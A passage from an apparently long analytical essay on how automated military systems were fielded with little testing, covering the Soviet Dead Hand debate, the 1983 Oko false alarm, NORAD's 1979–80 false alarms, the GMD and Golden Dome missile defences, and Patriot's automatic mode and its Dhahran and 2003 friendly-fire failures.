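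| Viktor Surikov, former deputy director of the main missile research institute | 11 September 1993 | He designed it, but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich, former missile-forces officer | 2003, in his book *C3* | A human crew made the final decision |

Korobushin gives the strongest testimony for the automatic system, because he had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He told Hines that it would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was not on.

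Korobushin's account calls for caution. The interviewers worked from notes, and Hines recalls that Korobushin revealed the system spontaneously and in anger. He was explaining why an American plan to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile, so he had a motive to make retaliation sound inevitable. Another general, Iurii Kirshin, told Hines that Korobushin knew the technology well but that officers of the missile forces did not see the General Staff's most sensitive plans. Kirshin thought Danilevich was better informed. But Kirshin was talking about strategy, and Korobushin might well have known more about the equipment in the silos.

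Kataev's apparent confirmation of Korobushin's account is not independent, because Kataev had sat in on Korobushin's interview six months earlier. When he said "definitely operational by the early 1980s", he was answering a question about the command rockets, which could have been ready by then without the automatic trigger.

Surikov contradicts both of them. Hines and colleagues record him saying that he and his staff designed the trigger, including its sensors, and that he presented it to the director of his institute and to Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry. By his account, both approved it, but Korobushin, as an adviser to Akhromeyev, then persuaded him to reject it. Hines infers that the rejection came after September 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff.

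Surikov is more believable, because an engineer has little to gain by telling a foreigner that the army turned down his invention. It is harder to explain why Korobushin would claim that a machine he had helped to reject was in service. He may have been thinking of an earlier version, or describing Perimeter loosely, since nobody at the silos had to push a button.

Danilevich's interview shows how easily the two systems can be confused, since someone who heard only the first half could have reported that the Soviet Union had a doomsday machine. Hines taped it, so the wording is more reliable than in the other cases. Danilevich first described a rocket that launched after seismic activity had shown that a massive strike had landed, and said the Americans had the same thing. Hines pointed out that in the American system somebody had to press a button, and Danilevich agreed. A little later he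 said that the fully automatic idea had been dropped.

Belyakov's memo is the only one of these accounts written at the time, and he wrote it for colleagues, with no foreign audience to impress. He complained in 1985 that a fully automatic system was being neglected, which would be hard to explain if one had been ready for several years. Somebody could have built the trigger later, but Podvig, who relies on Soviet documents as well as testimony, concludes that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this mode.

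Other specialists disagree. Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, wrote in the New York Times in October 1993 that Russia had a "doomsday machine", after interviewing Russian scientists who had worked on it. *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* (Cornwell, 1993) reported that other experts found the theory unlikely but by no means impossible. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga still believed in the early 2000s that the automatic trigger had become operational. News outlets, including The Moscow Times (2020), continued to repeat accounts of a system that would launch missiles automatically.

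These opinions are less independent than they look. The 2001 chapter concluded, as Podvig does now, that nobody had deployed the automatic version. But according to its notes, almost no information about Russian nuclear command was available, and much of the chapter's description came from Blair and Yarynich. Blair's scientists may have included some of the men Hines interviewed. Hines concluded in 1995 that the command rockets very probably existed and that the trigger had reached the design stage and possibly prototype testing. Given this evidence and Belyakov's memo, the most likely account is that designers and party officials promoted the automatic trigger, Akhromeyev rejected it in the mid-1980s, and it never went into service.

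### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, a Soviet rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, a test range east of Stalingrad. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that an R-36M intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan about 40 minutes later. Western satellites watched both launches, but nobody paid much attention. Blair later identified the first rocket as a command rocket. According to Cornwell's report of Blair's findings, the second missile was fired by remote control and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

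If Blair was right, this was a realistic test of the last two steps. The command rocket had to fly and transmit, the equipment in the silo had to receive and accept the order, and the missile had to launch without its crew. The 40-minute delay fits how long a command rocket broadcasts. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since it excludes only failure rates above 95%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. But engineers could repeat this kind of test as often as they could afford the rockets, and a failure would have shown them what to repair.

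The test could not show that the system would work in a nuclear war, because nobody had bombed the silo, disrupted the radio waves with nuclear explosions or destroyed the command post. Soviet engineers did study some of these dangers separately. Kalashnikov told Hines that they had used underground nuclear tests and large conventional explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site to find out whether silos and command centres would survive.

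More importantly for the Dead Hand, the test did not check whether an automatic system could correctly judge that an attack had taken place. The people running the test knew that there was no war, and they launched the first rocket on a schedule. The automatic trigger would have had to determine from its sensors whether there had been an attack, and it could have missed a real one or mistaken something else for one.

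Engineers could have partly tested for both mistakes. They could have placed the sensors near underground nuclear tests to see whether the sensors responded. They could also have run the sensors for years, disconnected from the rockets, and counted how often earthquakes, lightning or industrial explosions set them off. Yet ten years without a false trigger would have supported only the claim that one would occur less than about once every three years. The trial would also have taken place in peacetime, whereas Moscow was to switch the machine on only in a crisis, perhaps during a conventional war, when bombs might be falling near the sensors and communications might be failing for many reasons. No results from any such trial have become public.

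### As unlikely as an asteroid

Soviet designers set a numerical standard for their command system. Podvig reports that they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. His only source is a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, some three decades later. The standard applied to the command system as a whole, and may or may not have guided Perimeter's designers.

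Podvig gives no figure for the asteroid, but by modern estimates one at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. To show directly that unauthorised launches are that rare, the Soviet Union would have had to operate its missiles for 1.5 million years without one. Fifty years without an unauthorised launch support only the claim that the chance is below about 6% a year.

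So if the designers tried to show that they had met the standard, they must have argued from the structure of the system. Suppose an unauthorised launch requires three independent safeguards to fail in the same year, and each has a one in 100 chance of failing that year. All three would then fail together about once in a million years, which is rarer than the asteroid. An engineer can confirm by inspection that a disconnected link won't carry an order, much as Sandia's engineers could test their weak link in an oven.

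People are harder to include in such a calculation. Podvig says the designers studied how many should take part in a launch decision. Three officers can guard against one who is mad or disloyal, but they are much less useful against a false display that all three believe.

The standard also left out the most important error an automatic trigger could make, because it covered only unauthorised launches. If a Soviet leader had switched on the Dead Hand in a crisis and its sensors had then falsely detected a nuclear attack, the launch would arguably have been authorised. A command system could meet the asteroid criterion and still start a nuclear war by mistake.

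Danilevich said that engineers first worked to ensure that nobody could launch a weapon without permission, and then took up what he called the opposite question, how to guarantee that the weapons would be launched. These aims conflict, because every measure that lets missiles launch after the leadership is gone also removes a safeguard against a mistaken launch.

### A refusal without a failed test

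On the most likely account, Soviet commanders showed caution about the Dead Hand by refusing to give it the authority to launch, not by verifying it. None of their known reasons was a bad test result. Danilevich said that such a system could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that "automation is automation". The 2001 chapter mentions the fear that nobody could stop it. Anyone could have raised either objection after reading a description of the design.

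The Soviet decision partly supports the expectation that risk-averse institutions will keep untrustworthy machines out of dangerous jobs. Commanders kept the automatic launch system out without waiting for it to fail, and being able to do that is useful when a machine is so hard to test.

That protection was fragile, though. In Surikov's account, the head of his institute and the responsible party secretary had already approved the trigger, and Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it because he listened to one adviser. Nobody seems to have recorded what evidence would have changed Akhromeyev's mind, or what his successor would need to see before approving it. Belyakov was still asking for the system in 1985. He also wanted to tell the Americans when it was switched on, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. Such a system deters an enemy who believes in it even if it doesn't work properly,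 so its owners have less reason to verify that it does.

The Soviet Union also gave up fairly little by refusing automatic launch. Perimeter with a crew already provided most of what the Dead Hand would have. Danilevich added that mobile missiles and submarines would survive an attack, that several separate command centres could send the order, and that a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. The generals could keep people in charge, much as airlines without permission to land in fog could divert to another airport. A government with a few vulnerable missiles and one command bunker would give up more by refusing.

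The Soviet Union did let a radio signal launch missiles without their crews, a function it could test on a range. It apparently left people to judge whether a war had begun, and no range could reproduce that judgement. No witness says the commanders divided the work this way because of what they could test. The objections on record are about accidents and losing control.

All of this depends on Surikov and Danilevich being right. If Korobushin was right, the Soviet Union did install the automatic trigger and relied on keeping it switched off in peacetime. That would have prevented an earthquake from starting a war in peacetime, but it would also have meant giving the machine the decision to launch for the first time during a nuclear crisis, in conditions that nobody had been able to test.

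## Warning and missile-defence systems put on duty before testing was complete

Soviet commanders probably kept the Dead Hand out of service, but they accepted Oko ("eye"), a warning system in which computers made most of the judgements. Its satellites watched American missile fields, and computers at a control centre near Moscow worked out whether the satellites had seen a launch. Oko went on combat duty in 1982 after a decade of problems, and less than a year later it falsely reported an American attack.

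### The Oko satellites

Soviet radars could detect missiles only once they had risen over the horizon, which gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes of warning. The satellites were supposed to double this time by detecting a missile's hot exhaust just after launch (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

Oko, the Soviet satellite early-warning system, began limited operation in 1978, and the military formally accepted it in December 1982, although it had been unreliable for years and its problems continued. Podvig (2002) recounts in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that only seven of the 13 satellites launched between 1972 and 1979 worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges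 in 1983. The software also had faults.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko's computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The software classed this as a missile attack and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. The crew checked the equipment and programs and found nothing wrong, but they saw no launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that the system was too new to trust.

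A commission that answered to the defence minister reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden and his co-authors offer a likely reconstruction, though they call part of it a guess. The satellites looked at the American missile fields along a line that skimmed the edge of the Earth, so that a missile's exhaust would stand out against dark space and the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night the satellite, the missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensors.

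This alignment happens only around the equinox, so a trial at another time of year would have missed it. To find the fault, engineers would probably have had to run a working set of satellites through several autumns, which was difficult when so many satellites failed within months. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a different angle, so that a reflection could no longer produce a false signal from both angles at once.

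It is less clear that anyone rushed Oko into service. Petrov believed that the investigators tried to blame him to avoid admitting that the hardware had been rushed, but he had an obvious interest in that explanation, and ten years of development doesn't suggest haste. The Soviet military did have new reasons to want warning, however. In the early 1980s it was preparing to launch its missiles during an attack instead of after it, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe.

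Podvig thinks popular accounts, which credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, somewhat exaggerate the danger, for three reasons. Petrov's centre was the lowest of several command centres that assessed an alarm, and the others would probably have recognised the mistake. Their officers knew that the warning system was unreliable, because false alarms reached the General Staff fairly often. In January 1978, for example, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a simulated Chinese attack to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers called it off about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. Finally, even if everyone had believed the 1983 alarm, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command, and under Soviet procedure no missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons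 had exploded on Soviet territory.

The last reason is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's good judgement that night. The officers' distrust was a weaker safeguard, since people who expect false alarms may also dismiss a real one. Their distrust would also have faded if Oko had run for several years without a false alarm, even if the fault remained. The evidence is thin, as most of what we know about Soviet false alarms comes from memoirs and interviews. But if Podvig is right about the procedure, the military could risk putting Oko on duty early because it gave the system so little authority. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned launching in response to reliable data about an enemy launch. Podvig suspects this is partly meant to keep opponents guessing, but if Russia adopted that practice, a fault like the one in 1983 would be much more dangerous.

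### NORAD's computers

American planners relied on early warning more than the Soviets did, and by the late 1970s their war plans included an option to launch missiles during an attack. The warnings came from the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), whose computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado combined data from satellites and radars. The computers went into operation in 1966, and NORAD began planning to replace them almost immediately.

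In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that all major commands should use the same standard computers. NORAD objected, correctly, that these machines would not be good enough for its work. They were not designed to process data as it arrived, so NORAD's programmers spent nearly $3 million a year making them do so. *NORAD's Information Processing Improvement Program* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the cost overruns at more than $100 million. It also found that NORAD had indefinitely postponed 49 of its missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked the capacity. It recommended that NORAD be free to choose other machines and that the Air Force redesign the system. The Air Force took no effective action and "accepted the deficient system in September 1979", in the words of the GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981).

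According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the new computers became operational in the 129th month of the programme, but testing was not due to end until the 155th, in November 1981. The computers therefore processed live warnings for more than two years while testers were still working on them, and the most serious false alarms all came in that period.

The first was on 9 November 1979, when data simulating a huge Soviet attack passed from a test into the live warning display. William Burr's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents, quotes an account that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, gave to a colleague. A military aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone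 Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president was to direct a nuclear war had left without him.

Testers had been running the simulation on NORAD's own warning computers, though officials told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that a circuit happened to fail for a moment just as the test data went in. The last block of real messages was numbered 001 and the first block of test data 002, so the false data presumably looked like the next part of a genuine report.

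The second fault was simpler. NORAD regularly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Command posts received reports of 2 missiles coming from Soviet submarines, and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The same thing happened three days later, while NORAD was running the system to find the cause.

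Any computer can have a bad chip, but this system also had two design flaws. Its line checks looked like warnings, and no software compared the outgoing messages with the data NORAD had received. NORAD fixed both within months. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force also spent $16 million on a separate site where testers could work without touching the live system.

The Air Force had only partial warning of these problems. The 1978 audit was about capacity, cost and confused management, while in 1981 the same auditors attributed the false alarms to poor procedures and missing software checks. Someone who had read the earlier audit would not have predicted a faulty chip, but they would have known that the system was unfinished and still needed a separate test site, among other things. This fits Ding's argument that many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide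 what software to build and how to test it.

Ordinary pressures seem to have led to the new machines' acceptance in 1979. NORAD had to keep watch every day, the old machines could no longer meet its growing needs, and the new ones were already three years late. The auditors do not mention a deadline or a Soviet threat that forced the decision. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from the mid-1980s, reported that false events were still occurring. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1988) found that the Air Force was planning to accept a $72 million replacement unit that could not be installed because of design faults, which the contractor would correct in the next phase.

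Officers' ability to check the computers' reports directly against the satellites and radars protected the United States in 1979 and 1980. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another false alert might happen, and said that people reading the sensor data would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, because an alarm might coincide with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would be more likely to believe it.

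### A missile defence by 2004

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the American programme to defend the country against long-range missiles, had a clear deadline. It consists of interceptor rockets in silos in Alaska and California. Each rocket carries a "kill vehicle" that separates from it in space. Soldiers decide whether to fire, but the kill vehicle must then pick out the incoming warhead and steer into it without their help.

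At first, failed tests stopped deployment. The interceptor missed its target in January and July 2000, and that September President Clinton announced that he would not authorise deployment because he did not have enough confidence in the technology. He left the decision to his successor.

In January 2002 President Bush's defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, set up the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from the Pentagon's usual rules for setting requirements and buying weapons. Federal law normally forbids full production of a major weapon until the military has finished operational testing, in which ordinary users try the weapon in realistic conditions. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system formally remained a research programme, so it never reached the stage where this law applied and did not need a waiver.

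On 11 December 2002, the interceptor missed again because the kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket. Six days later, Bush announced that the United States would field the system by 2004. North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and in October 2002 American officials had accused it of secretly enriching uranium. Rumsfeld presented the first interceptors as a modest beginning that would be better than nothing.

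By then the interceptor had hit five targets in eight attempts. By the method used earlier for THAAD, that record shows only that it would hit more than about 29% of the time. Even that figure is generous, because in every test a slower substitute rocket carried the kill vehicle, and the target flew much the same path with a beacon on board to help guide the interceptor. In March 2003 the Pentagon's head of weapons buying told senators that he expected the system to be about 90% effective against a North Korean missile. But that August congressional auditors found that the agency had proved only two of the ten technologies the system depended on. Thomas Christie, who ran the Pentagon's test office, wrote early in 2004 that it was not clear what capability would have been demonstrated before the system went on duty. That April the auditors warned that its effectiveness would be "largely unproven".

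The United States placed the first interceptor of its Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system in a silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left the ground. When North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile in the summer of 2006, the United States put the system on alert, although the interceptor model in its silos had not yet hit a target. The North Korean missile broke up within a minute of take-off. That September, GMD hit a target for the first time since October 2002.

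| Tests | Attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2002, before the decision to field | 8 | 5 |
| 2004 to 2013 | 8 | 3 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 4 | 4 |

Published totals differ by an attempt or so, because they treat aborted tests differently.

The failures in the middle period show most clearly the consequences of fielding interceptors before testing them. In 2008 the agency began installing interceptors with a new kill vehicle that had never taken part in an intercept test. The vehicle missed in its first test, in January 2010, and missed again that December because vibration had upset its guidance. By then about ten of these interceptors were already in silos. Auditors later estimated that the cost of demonstrating and repairing the new design had grown from $236 million to more than $1 billion. In 2014 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, blamed the failures on bad engineering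 caused by the rush to field something.

The military regained some caution. In March 2013, after new threats from North Korea, it announced it would add 14 interceptors to the existing 30, but officials said they would not buy them until the new kill vehicle had passed a flight test, which it did in June 2014. GMD has not missed since, though four hits in a row support only the conclusion that its success rate is above 47%. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled a redesigned kill vehicle that had already cost more than $1 billion. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that its replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, passed two key tests in 2026 after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

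### When fielding early makes sense

Rumsfeld's argument has merit. If a missile is heading for Los Angeles and the defence has a 40% chance of stopping it, nobody would prefer no defence because the tests were incomplete. Waiting also carries a risk, which people who ask for more testing don't always consider. And once a system is in use, engineers learn things that no test plan would have included.

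The argument about protection is strongest when a failure leaves the country no worse off than it would be without the system. An interceptor that misses comes close to this, but a false warning can cause a response that would not otherwise have happened. So the argument is stronger for GMD than for NORAD's computers.

Even for interceptors, the argument holds only if the people who rely on them know how unreliable they are. Petrov knew Oko was unreliable. In October 2017, during a crisis with North Korea, President Trump said American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97% of the time. If each interceptor hits 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of four hits is about 97% (1 − 0.4⁴). As with THAAD, that calculation is valid only if the misses are independent, but GMD's interceptors had shared design faults. A president who believed the 97% figure might take risks he would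 not take if he thought the chance was nearer 60%.

In 2004 North Korea had not shown that any of its missiles could reach the American mainland, and it did not test one with that kind of range until 2017. In hindsight, the United States had about 13 years to build a better interceptor before it needed one. But nobody could have known this in 2002, when a planner could reasonably have expected such a missile by 2005.

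How much engineers learn from a system in use depends on what that use involves. Oko watched the sky every day, so its engineers learned something from every odd reflection, and by 2000 they had more than 15 years of these records to help them improve the software. In the 1991 Gulf War the US Air Force used two development models of Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground. They flew nearly every night with the maker's engineers on board, and learning by use worked very well. A GMD interceptor, however, sits in a silo. Crews can practise their procedures and technicians can learn maintenance, but only a flight test can show whether the kill vehicle works, and GMD went almost four years without a successful one after October 2002.

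THAAD's early record was worse than GMD's. It missed its target in its first six attempts, between 1995 and 1999, and the Army did not field it. Engineers redesigned the missile and resumed flight tests in 2005. The Army formed the first battery in 2008, and the new version has not missed a target in tests. The difference between the two records is not all due to patience, because THAAD has an easier job than GMD and the Army felt less political pressure to have it by a certain date. But it is hard to argue that GMD's developers learned faster because the system went on duty before testing was complete.

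Putting the system on duty also made it harder to act on bad test results. Two misses were enough to stop deployment in 2000. After two misses in 2010, deliveries of the new kill vehicle stopped, but the interceptors already in silos stayed in service because removing them would have left a visible gap in the country's defence.

### Golden Dome

People are now making the same arguments about a much larger system. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield against missiles of every kind, later named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space. It is the closest thing yet to the shield that Parnas thought nobody could test realistically. The argument for hurrying is again fear of an enemy. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), one senator argued that the United States had prepared for a small attack by a rogue state while its adversaries developed hypersonic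 and long-range cruise missiles.

Golden Dome's managers have unusual freedom. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, answers directly to the deputy defence secretary, according to Sherman (2025) in *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary*. The senator at the April hearing called his powers "extraordinary authorities". Erwin (2026) reported in *Pentagon casts Golden Dome as model for faster, risk-tolerant defense buying* that Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, has told investors the Pentagon is deliberately using Golden Dome to try out a new way of buying weapons, with more weight on speed and on contractors taking risks.

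Meanwhile the office that would check the results has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth announced that he would cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office from 94 people to 46 and end its use of contractors. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites several unnamed sources who said he did so partly because the office planned to oversee Golden Dome's testing, though that motive is hard to confirm. By October the office had also dropped 94 of the 251 programmes on its oversight list. According to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), two Democratic lawmakers complained that these included missile-defence projects that might become part of Golden Dome. In 2004 the test office had no power to stop GMD, but Christie's staff could at least tell Congress what the tests had not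 shown.

Testing has begun in a sensible order. The first large tests, in 2026, were designed to check the software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). These are the parts that Parnas worried about most, and finding their faults before the interceptors are in place is much cheaper than finding them later. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that senior senators have questioned whether the shield will work and what it will cost, which the Congressional Budget Office puts at up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The administration's first figure was $175 billion.

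The first flight test of the whole Golden Dome system, with sensors and space-based interceptors working together against several targets, is due in late 2028, according to *Pentagon Schedules Golden Dome Missile Shield Test Before 2028 Election*, on the news aggregator Particle.news. Hitting five out of five targets would support a success rate above about 55%, and only for the kinds of attack in the test. Trump has promised that the system will be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. If both dates hold, engineers will have a few months at most to fix any faults the test reveals.

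## Patriot: how automatic firing spread beyond its original guidance

The Army had better evidence about Patriot, an air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and short-range missiles, than anyone had about GMD when it went on duty. Studies during Patriot's development found that its automatic firing mode was unsuitable for ordinary air defence. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use that mode. Crews were relying on it by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

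### Firing rules from a different war

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. The radar detects an object and a computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

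Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives the fullest account of where these modes came from. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He describes the semi-automatic mode as a modest advance on Hawk, the Army's previous system. The automatic mode was a much bigger jump. One of the main contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's rules for engaging targets came from Safeguard.

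Safeguard, the first operational American defence against long-range missiles, ran only briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable for a system designed to intercept the first wave of Soviet warheads at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, people could not have kept up, and a wasted interceptor would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war.

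Patriot works much lower than Safeguard did, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, so its computer has to tell friends from enemies, which Safeguard's hardly had to do. Hawley calls the borrowed rules "brittle" here, meaning they could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. In automatic mode, operators could stop a shot but had few other ways to influence what the computer did.

Some people in the Army wanted automatic firing to be Patriot's normal mode. The development studies, in which Hawley took part, weakened their case, and the 1984 guidance advised against it. The Army still kept the automatic mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

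So far this is close to what the optimistic argument predicts. Researchers gathered evidence first, the results were bad, and the Army withheld the authority. But it did so only through guidance, and any crew could still switch on the automatic mode. The Army was also less strict about other bad results. Ding reports in *Machine Failing* that congressional auditors found it had gone ahead with production although tests had identified major problems. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early control panel could change the settings, and that the Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money.

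### Scuds in 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. It first faced them in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scuds, which travel at about five times the speed of sound. An engagement at that speed is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic.

This exception was defensible, because the early studies had warned against using the automatic mode on ordinary air threats, and there would have been little defence against Scuds without that mode. But the Army drew too much from the experience. It first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, and according to Hawley, pride in that record led to complacency and then to unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode.

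Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that over the following year the Army lowered its estimate of the Patriot's success rate to 79% against Scuds launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% against those fired at Israel. Congressional auditors later put the rate at 9%, and the Israeli military put it at 2%.

Even if true, the original claim would have shown only that the automatic mode could hit real missiles, whereas the danger was that it would mistake something else for a missile. The war's only evidence about that danger was anecdotal, and it was discouraging. Hawley mentions several reports of close calls in which the automatic mode misidentified friendly aircraft. Patriot didn't shoot any of them down, and the reports seem to have had little influence.

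### The clock at Dhahran

Patriot's deadliest failure of the war had a different cause. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer kept time. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and to predict a missile's path the software had to convert that count into seconds. A computer working in binary cannot store one tenth exactly, much as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits for the number, so each tick came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3.6 million ticks:

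3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A timing error of 0.34 seconds was enough for the Patriot to lose track of a Scud. After the radar first detects a likely missile, the computer predicts where it will appear next and examines only a small window around that point. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as confirmed. GAO's figures imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second and a window about 275 metres across. At that speed, the error moved the window by 687 metres, two and a half times its width.

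The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their batteries, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Israeli data showed that after eight hours the window had shifted by 20%. Patriot loses its target at 50%, and the error grows in proportion to running time, so the safe limit was easy to work out:

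8 hours × (50 ÷ 20) = 20 hours

According to GAO, Army officials never used the data to work this out. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

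Patriot's designers expected it to move around Europe to avoid detection, staying only a few hours in each place, and to fight aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf it stayed in one position for days and faced targets more than twice as fast. Although it may be impossible to test a missile shield against a real attack, somebody could have found this fault by leaving the computer running for a day and checking where the radar was looking. The Army carried out an endurance test after the war.

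### Warnings and weaker crews

In 1992 Hawley was working on a study of automation in air-defence command. He concluded from the published research and his own experience that the Army would have problems if it kept using the automatic mode. He told the people who developed Patriot and its training, but "got nowhere". He then made the argument in a paper, and at the end of the year he moved to other projects.

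Over the next decade the Army cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Ding cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had also identified the risk of Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Nobody corrected the fault or added it to the crews' training.

Much of this history comes from Hawley, who gave the warnings, later helped investigate the accidents and then wrote the account, so he has some interest in having been right. His 1992 paper was still unpublished when the accidents happened, so outsiders can't easily check what it predicted. But British and American inquiries with no stake in his reputation agree with his main point, that the Army had taught crews to trust the computer.

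### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The equipment sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

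The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. A simpler code could also have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay and could not see which aircraft were flying where across the wider area.

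The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world. The British board thought the definition should have been based on the weapons Iraq had. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed, and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

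The crew launched this missile manually, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer. They had followed the rules of engagement. American investigators found no negligence either, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, so commanders could check each target a second time. Meanwhile, pilots had become wary of Patriot. Two days after the loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

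On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two Patriot batteries told their command centre that an Iraqi missile was coming in, but there was no missile. Hawley attributes the false track to interference between radars, and Ding explains that Patriot radars close to each other and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If the radars were interfering with each other, the second report added very little to the first, because the same interference could have caused both, though two reports of the same missile must have seemed like good confirmation.

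The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. In the last part of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile that did not exist. It found the F/A-18 instead and killed White.

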